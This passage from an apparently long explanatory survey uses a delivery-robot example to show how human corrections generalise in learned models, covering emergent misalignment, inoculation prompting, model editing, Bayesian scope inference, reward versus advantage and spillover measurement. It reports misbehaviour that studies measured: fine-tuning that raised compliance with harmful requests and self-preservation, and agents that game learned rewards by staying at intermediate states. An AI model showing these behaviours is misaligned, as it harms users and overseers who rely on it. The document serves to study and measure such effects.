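| Random subspace of the same size, from the activations | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace, from the gradients | 26.6% | 26.7% |

The gradient version stops the trained weights from changing along the subspace, but training can apparently still activate the persona by changing the weights in other ways. The comparison isn't exact, because that experiment trained fewer of the model's weights. In the opposite test, adding the persona subspace to the original model's activations caused up to 45.4% of its answers to be misaligned.

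Timing also matters. Removing the subspace from an already fine-tuned model while it wrote its answers eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

Blocking the persona has a serious drawback, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0. Losing the bad advice is harmless, but the experiment doesn't show that blocking the persona can keep a narrow lesson while preventing its spread. A correction that relied on the persona might not take hold at all. Nadaf also tested only one model.

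Gentler interventions have had mixed results. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes changes in selected internal features linked to misalignment. This works for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returns with further training. Nadaf also describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They think training compensated for the steering.

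### Inoculation prompting

Another way to contain spread is to change the training prompts. Suppose the people who correct the robot's language model always type "STOP" in capitals. Fine-tuning on their edits could teach the model both to stop and to write everything in capitals. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose adding to the training examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always capitalize your responses", and leaving it out when people use the model.

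In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on maths answers written in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they included an instruction to capitalize, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts in three datasets, including the insecure code. Misalignment fell sharply in all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, which did not happen under Nadaf's projection. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the misalignment rate for GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%.

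Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. This fits Ren and Sutherland's formula, in which the training signal shrinks as the trained answer becomes more probable. The wording matters, since a similar prompt that didn't mention errors in the code had no effect. The educational framing in Betley and colleagues' experiment probably worked as a kind of inoculation too.

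Wichers and colleagues describe the mechanism with a simple mathematical model in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). In the model, k is the fraction of a change learned under the instruction that carries over to prompts without it. Suppose the instruction alone raises the rate of a trait from 5% to 80%, and training then raises it to 90%. Training has added 10 percentage points, instead of the 85 it would have added starting from 5%, so only 10 points carry over even if the transfer is complete (k = 1). The wanted behaviour also has to carry over, and they keep their instructions as simple as possible to help with this.

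Inoculation doesn't remove the trait completely. Tan and colleagues found that various system prompts still brought out misaligned answers. One was "You write insecure code", which doesn't ask for malice and wasn't used in training. The person also has to notice the unwanted trait before training starts, and someone who always types in capitals may not think of that as a trait.

### Edited facts whose consequences do not follow

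These remedies all limit spread, but a correction to a fact can also spread too little. Suppose the mailroom moves from the second floor to the third, and an engineer edits the robot's language model to give the new floor. The answer to "Which lift button do I press to deliver a letter?" should change too. If it doesn't, the robot will still go to the second floor, even though it can state the mailroom's new floor.

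The usual goal of model editing makes this failure likely. Stephan and colleagues describe the field as studying changes that should apply only to inputs fairly close to the edit. A question about lift buttons may not be close enough, even though its answer follows from the edited fact. Edits can fail even on rewordings, as in the study of image-question models described earlier. Getting the consequences right is probably harder, because the model has to combine the new fact with others.

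AlphaEdit (ICLR 2025) is an editing method that strictly limits how far an edit spreads. It treats a layer's weights W as a store of facts, in which an input vector x produces the output Wx. An edit adds a matrix Δ to W. AlphaEdit projects Δ onto the null space of the inputs that represent knowledge to preserve, so Δx = 0 for each of those inputs and their outputs stay the same.

A small example shows how this can also block consequences. The layer takes three numbers as input for each question and produces one output. The edit must raise the output for the mailroom question by 1 while changing the weights as little as possible.

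| Question | Input | Wanted change | Nothing protected | Canteen protected | Canteen and lift protected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which floor is the mailroom on? | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Which floor is the canteen on? | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Which lift button do I press to deliver a letter? | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

Protecting the canteen question keeps its answer correct but reduces the change for the lift question from 0.50 to 0.33. If the protected set includes the lift question, perhaps because its old answer was correct when the engineer collected the data, that answer can't change at all. Protecting more inputs leaves fewer directions for the edit, and if the protected inputs span every direction, no edit is possible.

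The same layer could get all three answers right if its weights changed by (1, 0, 0). The editor will find that solution if the engineer protects the canteen question and includes the lift question in the edit. Someone therefore has to work out which answers follow from the new fact, or have a language model list them, as GPT-4 listed the in-scope prompts for C3PO.

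## Working out how far the person meant the correction to apply

When a person grabs the delivery robot at a stairwell, the robot has to infer which other places it should avoid. Psychologists have long studied the similar problem of how people extend a property or a word from one or two examples to new cases.

### Three hypotheses about one catch

Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, trace the standard mathematical treatment to two sources. Shepard asked in 1987 how likely a new item is to share a property with a single known example, and Tenenbaum and Griffiths extended the analysis in 2001 to several examples. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a possible set of items with the property, and gives each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h). After an example x, Bayes' rule gives

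P(h | x) = P(x | h) P(h) / Σ P(x | h′) P(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. The probability that a new item has the property is the total probability of the hypotheses that include it.

Shepard argued that people generalize because they judge that two situations probably have the same consequence, even when they can easily tell the situations apart. Shared parameters spread a correction without any such judgement.

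Suppose the robot considers three hypotheses about what the person wants it to avoid. The numbers are invented.

| What the person wants the robot to avoid | Places | Prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only this spot | 1 | 0.2 |
| All stairwells | 10 | 0.5 |
| All drops, including stairwells and loading docks | 50 | 0.3 |

All three scopes include the spot where the person caught the robot, so that example rules out none of them. Its effect depends on P(x | h), the probability of getting this example if h is true. Under weak sampling, the example does not depend on the scope. The robot just happened to be at this stairwell, so the probabilities stay at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The probability that another stairwell is in scope is 0.5 + 0.3, or 80%, and the probability for a loading dock is 30%.

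Under strong sampling, the person picks the example at random from within the scope, so P(x | h) is 1 divided by the number of places. The three products are 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, 0.5 × 1/10 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 1/50 = 0.006. Dividing each by their sum gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The probability that another stairwell is in scope is now only 22%. The widest scope loses the most probability because a person who wanted to teach the robot about all 50 drops would have had only a 1 in 50 chance of picking this one.

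| Evidence | Another stairwell: happened to be there | Another stairwell: chosen example | Another drop: happened to be there | Another drop: chosen example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One catch | 80% | 22% | 30% | 2% |
| A second catch at the same stairwell | 80% | 2% | 30% | Below 0.1% |
| A second catch at a different stairwell | 100% | 100% | 38% | 2% |
| Catches at three different stairwells | 100% | 100% | 38% | 0.5% |

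A second catch at a different stairwell rules out the possibility that the correction applies only at the first spot, so under both assumptions it now applies at every stairwell. The two assumptions still lead to different conclusions about the loading dock, and the difference grows with more catches at stairwells.

The priors matter a great deal after one catch. Moving 0.15 of the prior from "only this spot" to "all stairwells" raises the 22% to 59%. The choice of hypotheses matters too. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) applies this model to a game in which players see a few numbers and guess which others belong with them. Its hypotheses include rules, such as "powers of two", and ranges, such as "20 to 30". A robot could likewise consider "anywhere within ten metres of here" alongside "all stairwells", and a catch on another floor would be strong evidence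 against the first.

### Did the person choose the example?

Weak sampling seems to fit most catches better, because the robot's own policy took it to the stairwell and the person only reacted. Strong sampling fits better if the person walks the robot to a stairwell to show it what to avoid.

Weak sampling also lets the robot learn from the times when nobody stepped in. Suppose the robot drove along the edge of a loading dock while someone watched who would have stepped in nine times out of ten if they minded. Because that person didn't step in, the robot multiplies the probability of "all drops" by 0.1. After rescaling, the chance that the correction covers other drops falls from 30% to 4%. This only works if the robot knows that someone was watching.

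People take account of how an example was chosen, though perhaps not strongly. In a 2007 study, learners saw three examples of a new word's meaning, and extended the word less widely when a knowledgeable teacher had picked the examples than when the learners had picked them. The effect in adults was very large (1.49 standard deviations), but the experiment included only 14 adults. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated it five times. Their first attempt, which analyzed 195 people, found an effect of 0.17, which could have been due to chance. The five attempts together confirmed that the effect exists but is smaller than the original study suggested.

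Navarro and colleagues think that most people assume something in between. In their model, an example is a strong sample with probability θ and a weak one otherwise:

P(x | h) = (1 − θ) / N + θ / |h|

Here N is the number of all possible items and |h| is the number in the hypothesis. In their two experiments, most people generalized as this mixture predicts, but θ varied widely from person to person. The experiments studied learners, but someone who corrects a robot may well expect it to learn as they would.

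In the robot's case, an even mixture (θ = 0.5) gives the same estimate as pure strong sampling. In a building with 1,000 places, both give another stairwell a 22% chance of being in scope, and even θ = 0.01 gives only 38%. A catch at exactly this spot is so much more likely if the person chose it than if it happened by chance that even a small probability of choice lowers the estimate. A designer who wants the robot to generalize from single catches therefore has to be almost certain that people don't choose them.

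Repeated catches in the same place can add little evidence. Navarro and colleagues give the example of someone learning how strong beer is, who learns nothing from a second bottle of the same brand. Similarly, if the robot's morning route passes the same stairwell every day, ten catches there are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. If the robot counted them as ten examples the person had chosen, it would become practically certain that the other stairwells were fine.

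### Reward, value or advantage

The robot also has to work out what the feedback measures. Suppose that at the top of the stairs it goes forward half the time and turns left the other half. Going forward ends the trip with a reward of −1, and turning left gives no immediate reward but leads to a delivery, which makes it worth 0.7. The state's value is the average, −0.15. A person who knows all this could still give several different ratings.

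| What the rating expresses | "Forward" | "Left" | Both, once the robot always turns left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for this step | −1 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Long-term value | −1 | 0.7 | Unchanged |
| Advantage over current behaviour | −0.85 | +0.85 | −1.7 and 0 |
| Advantage over the best behaviour | −1.7 | 0 | Unchanged |

How a correction should change the values of distant states depends on whether the person meant it as a reward or as a long-term value. If they meant a reward, the algorithm should include it in the TD target and let bootstrapping carry it back to earlier states. If they meant a long-term value, the algorithm should store it as a Q value without adding later ratings to it, and earlier states can then bootstrap from it.

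An advantage over current behaviour should change the policy at the top of the stairs without directly changing the values of earlier states. The corridor's value then changes because the robot behaves better. Once the robot always turns left, the value at the top of the stairs rises from −0.15 to 0.7, and the value one step earlier rises by 0.77 at γ = 0.9. A scolding should therefore eventually raise the corridor's value, whereas an algorithm that treated the −0.85 as a reward would at first lower it. At a stairwell where the robot already turns left, the same praise should change nothing.

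MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's ratings depend on what the learner usually does. Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. For two rounds the dog either walked straight across the squares, took a long way round, or took the best route. In the third round every dog took the long way round, and people rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 from people whose dog had crossed the squares before, −18.3 from those whose dog had taken the long way all along, and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best route.

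The same step earned praise or blame depending on the dog's history, so neither a fixed reward nor a fixed long-term value can be the whole explanation. The advantage reading doesn't fit perfectly either, because a dog that always takes the long way has an advantage of 0 when it does so again, yet it got the lowest average rating. People seem to have compared the dog with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

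The COACH algorithm uses the person's feedback in the policy update where other algorithms use the TD error, so it needs no critic. People react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and the test robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the feedback concerned an action 6 to 24 steps back. COACH keeps several eligibility traces that fade at different rates, and the trainer decides how far back a piece of feedback reaches by choosing which trace to apply.

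In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) favour the last row of the table for comparisons between two recorded stretches of behaviour. They assume that people prefer the stretch with less regret, which is the total value lost by not taking the best action at each step. Suppose every step costs 1, and one robot takes two steps towards the mailroom while another takes two steps away from it. Both receive a total reward of −2, so the usual preference model predicts that people will split evenly between them. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better than the usual one.

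If people do judge by regret, the usual training method learns the advantage relative to the best behaviour and wrongly treats it as reward. Knox and colleagues show that this would be harmless if the estimates were perfect. The best action in every state would earn exactly 0 and all others less, so picking the highest immediate reward would be optimal at any γ, and no penalty would spread back to a state from which the robot can still act well.

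If estimation error puts the best action in some state slightly above 0, the robot can collect reward by going round in circles, as in Knox and Stone's positive circuits. Subtracting each state's highest estimate from the estimates for all its actions removes the problem. In 90 small grid worlds, the corrected reward led to the same behaviour as choosing the action with the highest estimate. Knox and colleagues recommend just choosing that action, with no bootstrapping. They make a similar point about chatbots, whose training often treats each answer as if the conversation ended there. This is odd if the training signal is a reward, but it makes sense if the signal is an advantage, because an advantage already takes the rest of the conversation into account.

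Both advantage readings leave out what the person believes about the robot. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, imagine a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better only if the car steers perfectly, so the right preference depends on how well the car will drive after training. In their experiment, changing what people believed about the agent's abilities changed their preferences. If a person steers the delivery robot away from the stairs only because a bad wheel makes it wobble, the correction should apply to every narrow ledge in the building until someone fixes the wheel.

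### Means and ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how harmful it can be to mistake long-term value for reward. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, and the agent then returns to the common state.

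Suppose leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average and the goal is worth 1,000. Going round the loop takes 102 steps and earns 999, about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 50 instead of −1, because people approved of the agent for getting there. By the learned reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 50 per step, while going round the loop earns only about 10.3. The agent therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

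Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect in their example if the goal is valuable enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. They also show how ordinary reward learning can produce this mixture. If people compare single steps from the same state and take the future into account, the reward learned from unlimited data equals the value function plus a constant.

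In general, the problem arises when the agent can't often reach the real goal but can easily revisit a state that is useful only as a step towards it. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. One agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be common, but their theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example.

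If praise for turning away from the stairs counts as a reward, it could trap the delivery robot in the same way, since the robot can repeat the turn all day but deliver each parcel only once. If the praise counts as an advantage, the robot learns only to turn left if it is ever at the stairs.

### One feature at a time

A hand on the robot changes several things at once, and the person may have meant only one of them. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, let people push a robot arm while it worked, and treated each push as evidence about what they wanted. The arm's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a cup's height above the table. After a push, the software estimates the path the person had in mind and updates the weights:

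θ_new = θ + α[Φ(person's path) − Φ(robot's path)]

Φ is each feature's total along the path. The new weights apply everywhere, so an arm that someone pushes closer to one table will also move closer to the next. When the arm only bent its planned path in the direction of the push, the correction carried over less well, and in a simulation the person had to make more corrections and use more effort.

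A correction can also change the weights of features the person affected only by accident. Suppose the person pulls the delivery robot away from the stairs, which raises "distance from drops" by 0.6 and, because the corridor is narrow, "closeness to walls" by 0.2. With α = 0.5, the two weights rise by 0.3 and 0.1, and the robot starts staying close to walls throughout the building. To address this, Losey and colleagues update only the weight of the feature that changed most. The weight on drops still rises by 0.3, but the weight on walls does not change.

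In simulation, updating every feature and updating only one worked equally well when the person pushed perfectly. When the person tended to pull the cup towards their own body by accident, the arm needed correction on an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated every feature and 3.56 if it updated one. In a study with 12 people, updating one feature at a time brought the learned weights closer to the right ones when two features were wrong. When only the height was wrong, the two rules did not differ significantly overall, but updating every feature gave a more accurate result for the height itself.

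In an earlier experiment, ten people rated a robot arm that learned from pushes as much better at understanding them than one that didn't (5.1 compared with 1.7 out of 7), but no more predictable. A person can be pleased with what a robot learned from a correction and still not know where else the robot will apply it.

Picking the largest change also assumes that the robot has a feature for the person's reason. If the person pulled it back because the floor was wet and it can't detect water, the rule will attribute the correction to whichever feature changed most. Bayes' rule has the same weakness, because the probabilities of the listed hypotheses always add up to 1, even if all of them are wrong. Wang and Fitzgerald describe a remedy by Bobu and colleagues, whose robot estimates how confident it can be that its current model explains the correction. When that confidence is low, the robot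 should follow the correction in that situation and change little elsewhere.

### Following people where they agree

*BEE* limits the inference in another way, by checking which parts of people's corrections are consistent. It starts from a large pretrained model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. That model stays fixed, and a small policy learns to adjust its proposals. A separate correction model predicts how a person would change each proposal, giving a mean and a standard deviation σ for every dimension of the action, such as the angle of one joint. Training then keeps the following average below a fixed limit:

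ρ = average over dimensions of [(policy's action − predicted correction) / σ]²

If people always turn the delivery robot to nearly the same heading but at very different speeds, σ might be 0.05 for heading and 0.2 for speed. A deviation of 0.1 then adds 4 to the sum for heading but only 0.25 for speed. The policy therefore has to copy the heading closely but can vary its speed to earn more reward.

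Corrections to a real arm plugging in a phone charger did vary in this way, with about three times as much spread in the least consistent joint as in the most consistent one. Across three real tasks and one simulated task, *BEE* succeeded in 91.2% of trials, compared with 57.5% for RLT, an earlier method that also learns from human corrections, given the same amount of robot data. With about three times as much data, RLT narrowed the gap considerably on the charger task. A version of *BEE* with one limit for the whole action did just as well on the charger task, but far worse at hanging a bag of snacks on a rack.

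The method needs several corrections to estimate whether people agree. A single correction gives a heading and a speed but not how much either would vary, and according to the paper, its estimates of σ are less reliable where corrections are sparse. Even when people make the same correction, they may not mean it to apply equally widely. Ten people may all turn the robot left at one stairwell but disagree about whether the correction should also apply to ramps.

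### When to spread, when to hold back and when to ask

A correction should spread widely when the other places share the cause of the problem and the context is stable. The robot falls at any stairwell for the same reason, so one catch is evidence about all of them, however different the carpet looks. But a correction that depends on the robot's wobbly wheel or today's wet floor can be right everywhere now and wrong next week. Repeated agreement helps most when it comes from different places and different people, and it also protects against occasional mistakes. Even if people catch the robot outside the intended scope at one-twentieth of the rate inside it, a second catch at a different stairwell reduces the probability that the correction applies to "only this spot" from 20% to about 1% under weak sampling.

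Exceptions are a reason to spread a correction less widely. Suppose people have stopped the robot at two stairwells, and someone then lets it pass a third, which has a gate that is always shut. Both remaining hypotheses included that stairwell, so Bayes' rule, strictly applied, eliminates both. The robot needs a narrower hypothesis, such as "stairwells without a gate". If it can't detect gates, it should keep the correction close to the places where people gave it.

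A correction should also stay local when it may have been a mistake, and the data on takeovers show that people often steer poorly. It should stay local too when the reason for it lies outside the task, as when someone moves the robot aside to let a stretcher pass. In that case, it may be right to leave the values unchanged.

How cautiously the robot behaves is a separate question from how far it thinks the correction applies. If a fall is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, the robot should avoid any place with more than about a 1% chance of being in scope, including the other drops, even at 2%. But under strong sampling, a robot following this rule whose route passes all 49 other places once a day would make about 46 unnecessary detours a day. It would never find out that they were unnecessary, because it would no longer go near those places.

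The robot has good reason to ask here. Two yes-or-no questions, one about other stairwells and one about other drops, would take someone a few seconds to answer and would settle which of the three hypotheses is right. It is better to start with the question whose answer is harder to predict. That is the question about other drops (30%) if the robot merely happened to be at the stairwell, and the question about other stairwells (22%) if the person chose the example. "Why did you stop me?" could be a better question than either, since the answer might be something that isn't on the robot's list, such as a wet floor or a stretcher.

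People will stop answering if the robot questions them after every correction, so it should save its questions for corrections that could change its behaviour in many places. Their answers also depend on which cases they have thought of. Someone who says "all stairwells" may not have the gated one in mind. C3PO used a language model to write prompts just outside the scope, which required a guess about the same kind of boundary. The robot could similarly show the person pictures of a ramp, a loading dock and a gated stairwell, and ask about each.

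## Measuring how far a correction reached

The delivery robot's engineers can ask the person who made a correction whether it applies to ramps, but they will learn only how far the person meant it to apply. They need an experiment to measure how far it spread through the learned value function.

### Three versions of the same system

The engineers make two copies of the system as it was just before the correction and keep the original unchanged. One copy gets the correction. The other copy, the control, gets a comparable update unrelated to stairs, such as a person's adjustment to how the robot parks at its charger. The engineers then run all three versions on the same probes, which are states or prompts they chose before seeing any results.

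The control should match the correction in everything except content. Both copies need the same number of updates, the same learning rate and the same other training data in the same order. Ideally, the two updates also have gradients of similar size.

Each probe gets three labels: how many steps it is from the corrected state, how similarly the network represents the two states, and whether the person would want the correction to apply there. The kernel ratio k(u, s) / k(s, s) can measure this similarity.

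| Probe | Steps to the stairwell | Similarity | In scope | Likely cause of a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor on the way to the stairwell | 10 | Low | Partly | Bootstrapping |
| Stairwell in another building | No route | High | Yes | Shared parameters |
| Ramp in another building | No route | High | No | Shared parameters |
| Office in another building | No route | Low | No | General drift, if the control changes it too |

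Sorting by steps alone can confuse the two kinds of spread, because moments close together in time usually also look alike, as they did in Bengio and colleagues' Atari tests.

The engineers should run the probes right after the update and again after further training. An early test misses changes that bootstrapping has not yet carried back to earlier states, as in the five-state corridor, and a late test can miss an effect that has faded.

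### Why the comparison needs a control

An ordinary update to a deep Q-network can change the best action in about 10% of states, whatever the update was about. If the engineers compared the corrected copy only with the original, they would attribute all those changes to the correction.

*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Speck and Shepard trained 32 small language models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters. Early in training, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch with either one of two short passages or a string of random characters. For some models, they left the batch unchanged. Models with the same random seed were identical up to that point and were trained on the same data afterwards.

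Fifty steps later, models that had read a passage gave each of its tokens about 4% more probability, on average, than models that had read the other passage. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this difference. But the largest difference they found then between the altered and unaltered models was on a passage that the altered models had never read. They attribute it to drift that all the altered models shared. Without the second passage as a control, the drift would have looked like a lasting effect of what the models had read.

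The same experiment shows why the engineers can't simply measure how far the weights moved. At the end of training, the weights of an altered model and its unaltered twin were 44% as far apart as those of two models with different seeds. Random characters moved the weights about as far as the real passages did. Speck and Shepard also measured the loss barrier, which is how much the prediction error rises along a straight line between two sets of weights. By that measure, the twins were only 3% as far apart as models with different seeds.

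### Changes in value and changes in action

Suppose the correction has these effects at two places where it shouldn't apply:

| Place | Preferred action | Alternative | Fall in the best value | Does the action change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramp | "Forward" falls from 0.60 to 0.40 | "Turn back" stays at 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| Office doorway | "Go in" falls from 0.52 to 0.49 | "Wait" stays at 0.50 | 0.02 | Yes |

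The engineers need a report of both value changes and action changes, because value changes alone would make the ramp look like the main problem and action changes alone would include only the doorway. At the doorway, the robot now waits outside an office it should enter, which someone will notice today. At the ramp, it still behaves correctly, but the lower value will enter the targets for earlier states, and another fall of just over 0.1 would make the robot turn back.

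The equivalent for a language model is to report changes in the probabilities of answers separately from changes in what the model writes. Speck and Shepard's 4% would rarely change a written answer. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so one can answer the same prompt differently without any training in between. The engineers should therefore collect several answers to each prompt from all three versions.

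### The churn metric

The simplest summary of these changes is churn, which Tang and Berseth average over a reference set of inputs outside the training batch:

churn = average over x in the reference set of d(f_after(x), f_before(x))

Here f_before and f_after are the network's outputs before and after the update, and d measures the distance between them. For a critic, d can be the absolute difference between two Q values. If d is 1 when the preferred action changes and 0 otherwise, churn is the share of states where the robot would now act differently.

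Churn doesn't depend on whether a change was wanted. Suppose one update changes the values of all 1,000 states in a reference set by 0.01, and another changes the values of only ten states, by 1 each. Both have a churn of 0.01. If those ten states are the building's stairwells, the second update may be almost exactly what the person wanted.

The average also depends on the reference set. A random sample from the robot's memory would be mostly ordinary corridor, so a serious error at the few ramps would barely change the average. Churn after one update doesn't predict churn after many, because later changes can cancel earlier ones or add to them. The metric is more useful if the engineers calculate it separately for each group of probes and subtract the control's churn.

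### A worked example

Suppose a person edits one answer from the robot's language model, changing "go forward" at a stairwell to "stop". The engineers prepare 100 in-scope prompts about other stairwells, and the original model answers all 100 wrongly. They add 100 near-scope prompts about ramps and striped floors, and 100 out-of-scope prompts about parcels and lifts. These numbers are invented.

| Prompts | Answers changed by the correction | Answers changed by the control | Net |
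| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-scope | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Near-scope | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Out-of-scope | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Recall is the share of in-scope answers that the correction changed, here 76%. Precision is the share of all changes that were in scope, which is 76 / (76 + 26 + 1), or about 74%. Without the control, recall would be 80% and precision 70%. Low recall indicates undergeneralization, and low precision indicates overgeneralization.

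The precision of 74% applies only when the three test groups are the same size. In daily use, perhaps 10 of every 1,000 prompts concern stairwells, 40 are near-scope and 950 are out of scope. At the same net rates, the correction would change 7.6, 10.4 and 9.5 answers in these groups, and precision would be about 28%. The out-of-scope prompts, where the correction seemed harmless, would produce almost as many unwanted changes as the near-scope ones.

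That estimate is also very uncertain, because it relies on a difference of one answer in 100. If the changes in the two copies are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about ±6 percentage points. Reducing it to ±1 point would take roughly 3,300 out-of-scope prompts, which are usually the easiest to collect because almost any ordinary prompt will do.

For the in-scope group, the engineers should count a changed answer only if the person would accept the new one. If the model now writes "turn round and go back to the lift" instead of "stop", its answer has changed but may still be wrong.

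### How training one trait changes others

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, risk-taking and compliance with harmful requests. They strengthened one trait at a time and measured how much each of the others changed (the spillover).

They used four methods: a system prompt that asked for the trait, eight examples of it in the prompt, SFT on 50 examples, and GRPO with a score for the trait as the reward. The last two changed the model's weights. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base version from before assistant training, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, but only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four methods.

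Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for each trait, on at least 100 test questions per trait. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A → B) = z_B(model after strengthening A) − z_B(original model)

where z_B is the model's standardized score for trait B:

z_B(model) = (1/σ_B) × average over test questions of log[q / (1 − q)], with q = (score + 0.5) / 101

The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 90 to 99 counts almost as much as one from 50 to 90, because a model that already shows a trait strongly has little room to show more of it. Dividing by σ_B, the standard deviation of the transformed scores for trait B, puts all traits on a common scale.

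The average size of the change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the trained trait (median ratio 0.27). The ratio was similar for all four methods. Stronger training of a trait tended to cause more spillover.

Some of the spillover was worrying. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 on this scale and made the models less agreeable. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation score by 1.10.

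Hunter and colleagues then tested ways to predict the spillover from SFT. The table gives the rank correlation between each prediction and the measured spillover, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Prediction based on | Correlation with SFT spillover |
| --- | --- |
| The same SFT experiment on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training other traits | 0.58 |
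| GRPO on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | About 0.35 |
| Training on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
| The spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

The result for other models suggests that an engineer could first try a correction on a model that costs less to train. Trying it in a system prompt costs even less because it requires no training. Both methods predict the ranking of side effects better than their exact size, and with a correlation of 0.71, some side effects may still be unexpected.

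The third row of the table shows what Hunter and colleagues call drift, a change that doesn't depend on the trained trait. To predict how training A would change B, they averaged the changes in B from training all the other traits. This average used no information about A, but it predicted spillover as accurately as a system prompt with instructions to show A.

In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model show less concern for the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim sentience more often. These changes had a correlation of 0.88 with the differences between the model and its base version. One explanation is that almost any fine-tuning partly undoes the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

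To check this, Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on three neutral datasets, built in the same way but without targeting any particular trait. The resulting shifts only partly resembled drift (a correlation of 0.46) and tended to be smaller. In Qwen3.5-9B, the score for caring about the user fell by 0.34 after neutral training and by an average of 0.99 after training on other traits.

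Examples that strongly express any trait may share features that neutral ones lack, such as a more forceful tone, so a bland control may remove too little. A blunt correction should have a blunt control. The engineers could use several unrelated corrections as controls and subtract their average effect.

Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so each result includes some random variation. They also excluded 24 of 240 runs because the target trait had hardly changed. Excluding them makes sense for studying successful training, but an engineer would want to know when a correction fails to change its target and still has side effects.

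Answers written to show one trait also usually hint at other traits, so some of the spillover may come from the examples themselves. Even the smallest training set had 50 examples. The ratio of 0.27 therefore can't be used to estimate the side effects of one edited answer.

### What a single example can do

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) came closer to measuring how far one correction reached. Li and Gu trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on a single arithmetic problem about the cost of a payphone call. The problem leaves out the initial price per minute, so the right response is to say it can't be answered. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the price was missing, but made one up anyway.

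For each of ten updates, the model wrote 32 answers to the problem. Training then moved its token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy prompted to abstain if a question was unanswerable. Li and Gu tested the trained model on 744 other questions in mathematics, history and science. As a control, they repeated the training with the missing price restored and the rest of the problem unchanged.

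| Training problem for the 4-billion-parameter model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0% | 90.6% |
| Payphone problem with the price missing | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Payphone problem with the price restored | 45.8% | 90.3% |
| A different answerable arithmetic problem | 60.9% | 90.3% |
| An answerable algebra problem | 50.0% | 91.8% |

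One problem about a payphone changed how the model answered questions about history and graduate-level science. The gain was 40 percentage points against the matched control but only 25 points against the other arithmetic problem, so the choice of control can greatly change the estimated reach. The model also did slightly worse outside the intended scope, wrongly abstaining on 3.2% of answerable questions, up from none.

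This was not a human correction in the usual sense, since no one responded to a particular mistake. The instruction to abstain was a general rule for any unanswerable question, so Li and Gu intended its wide reach. Their result doesn't show whether a narrower correction, such as "stop at this stairwell", would stay narrow.

No published experiment appears to have measured the full reach of a single human correction in a large model, with a matched control and probes inside and outside the correction's scope. Model-editing studies come close, because they change one fact at a time and test rewordings and unrelated questions. But they usually take their facts from prepared datasets and often use special editing algorithms to make the changes. Stephan and colleagues started with single sentences of feedback, but turned each one into many training prompts.

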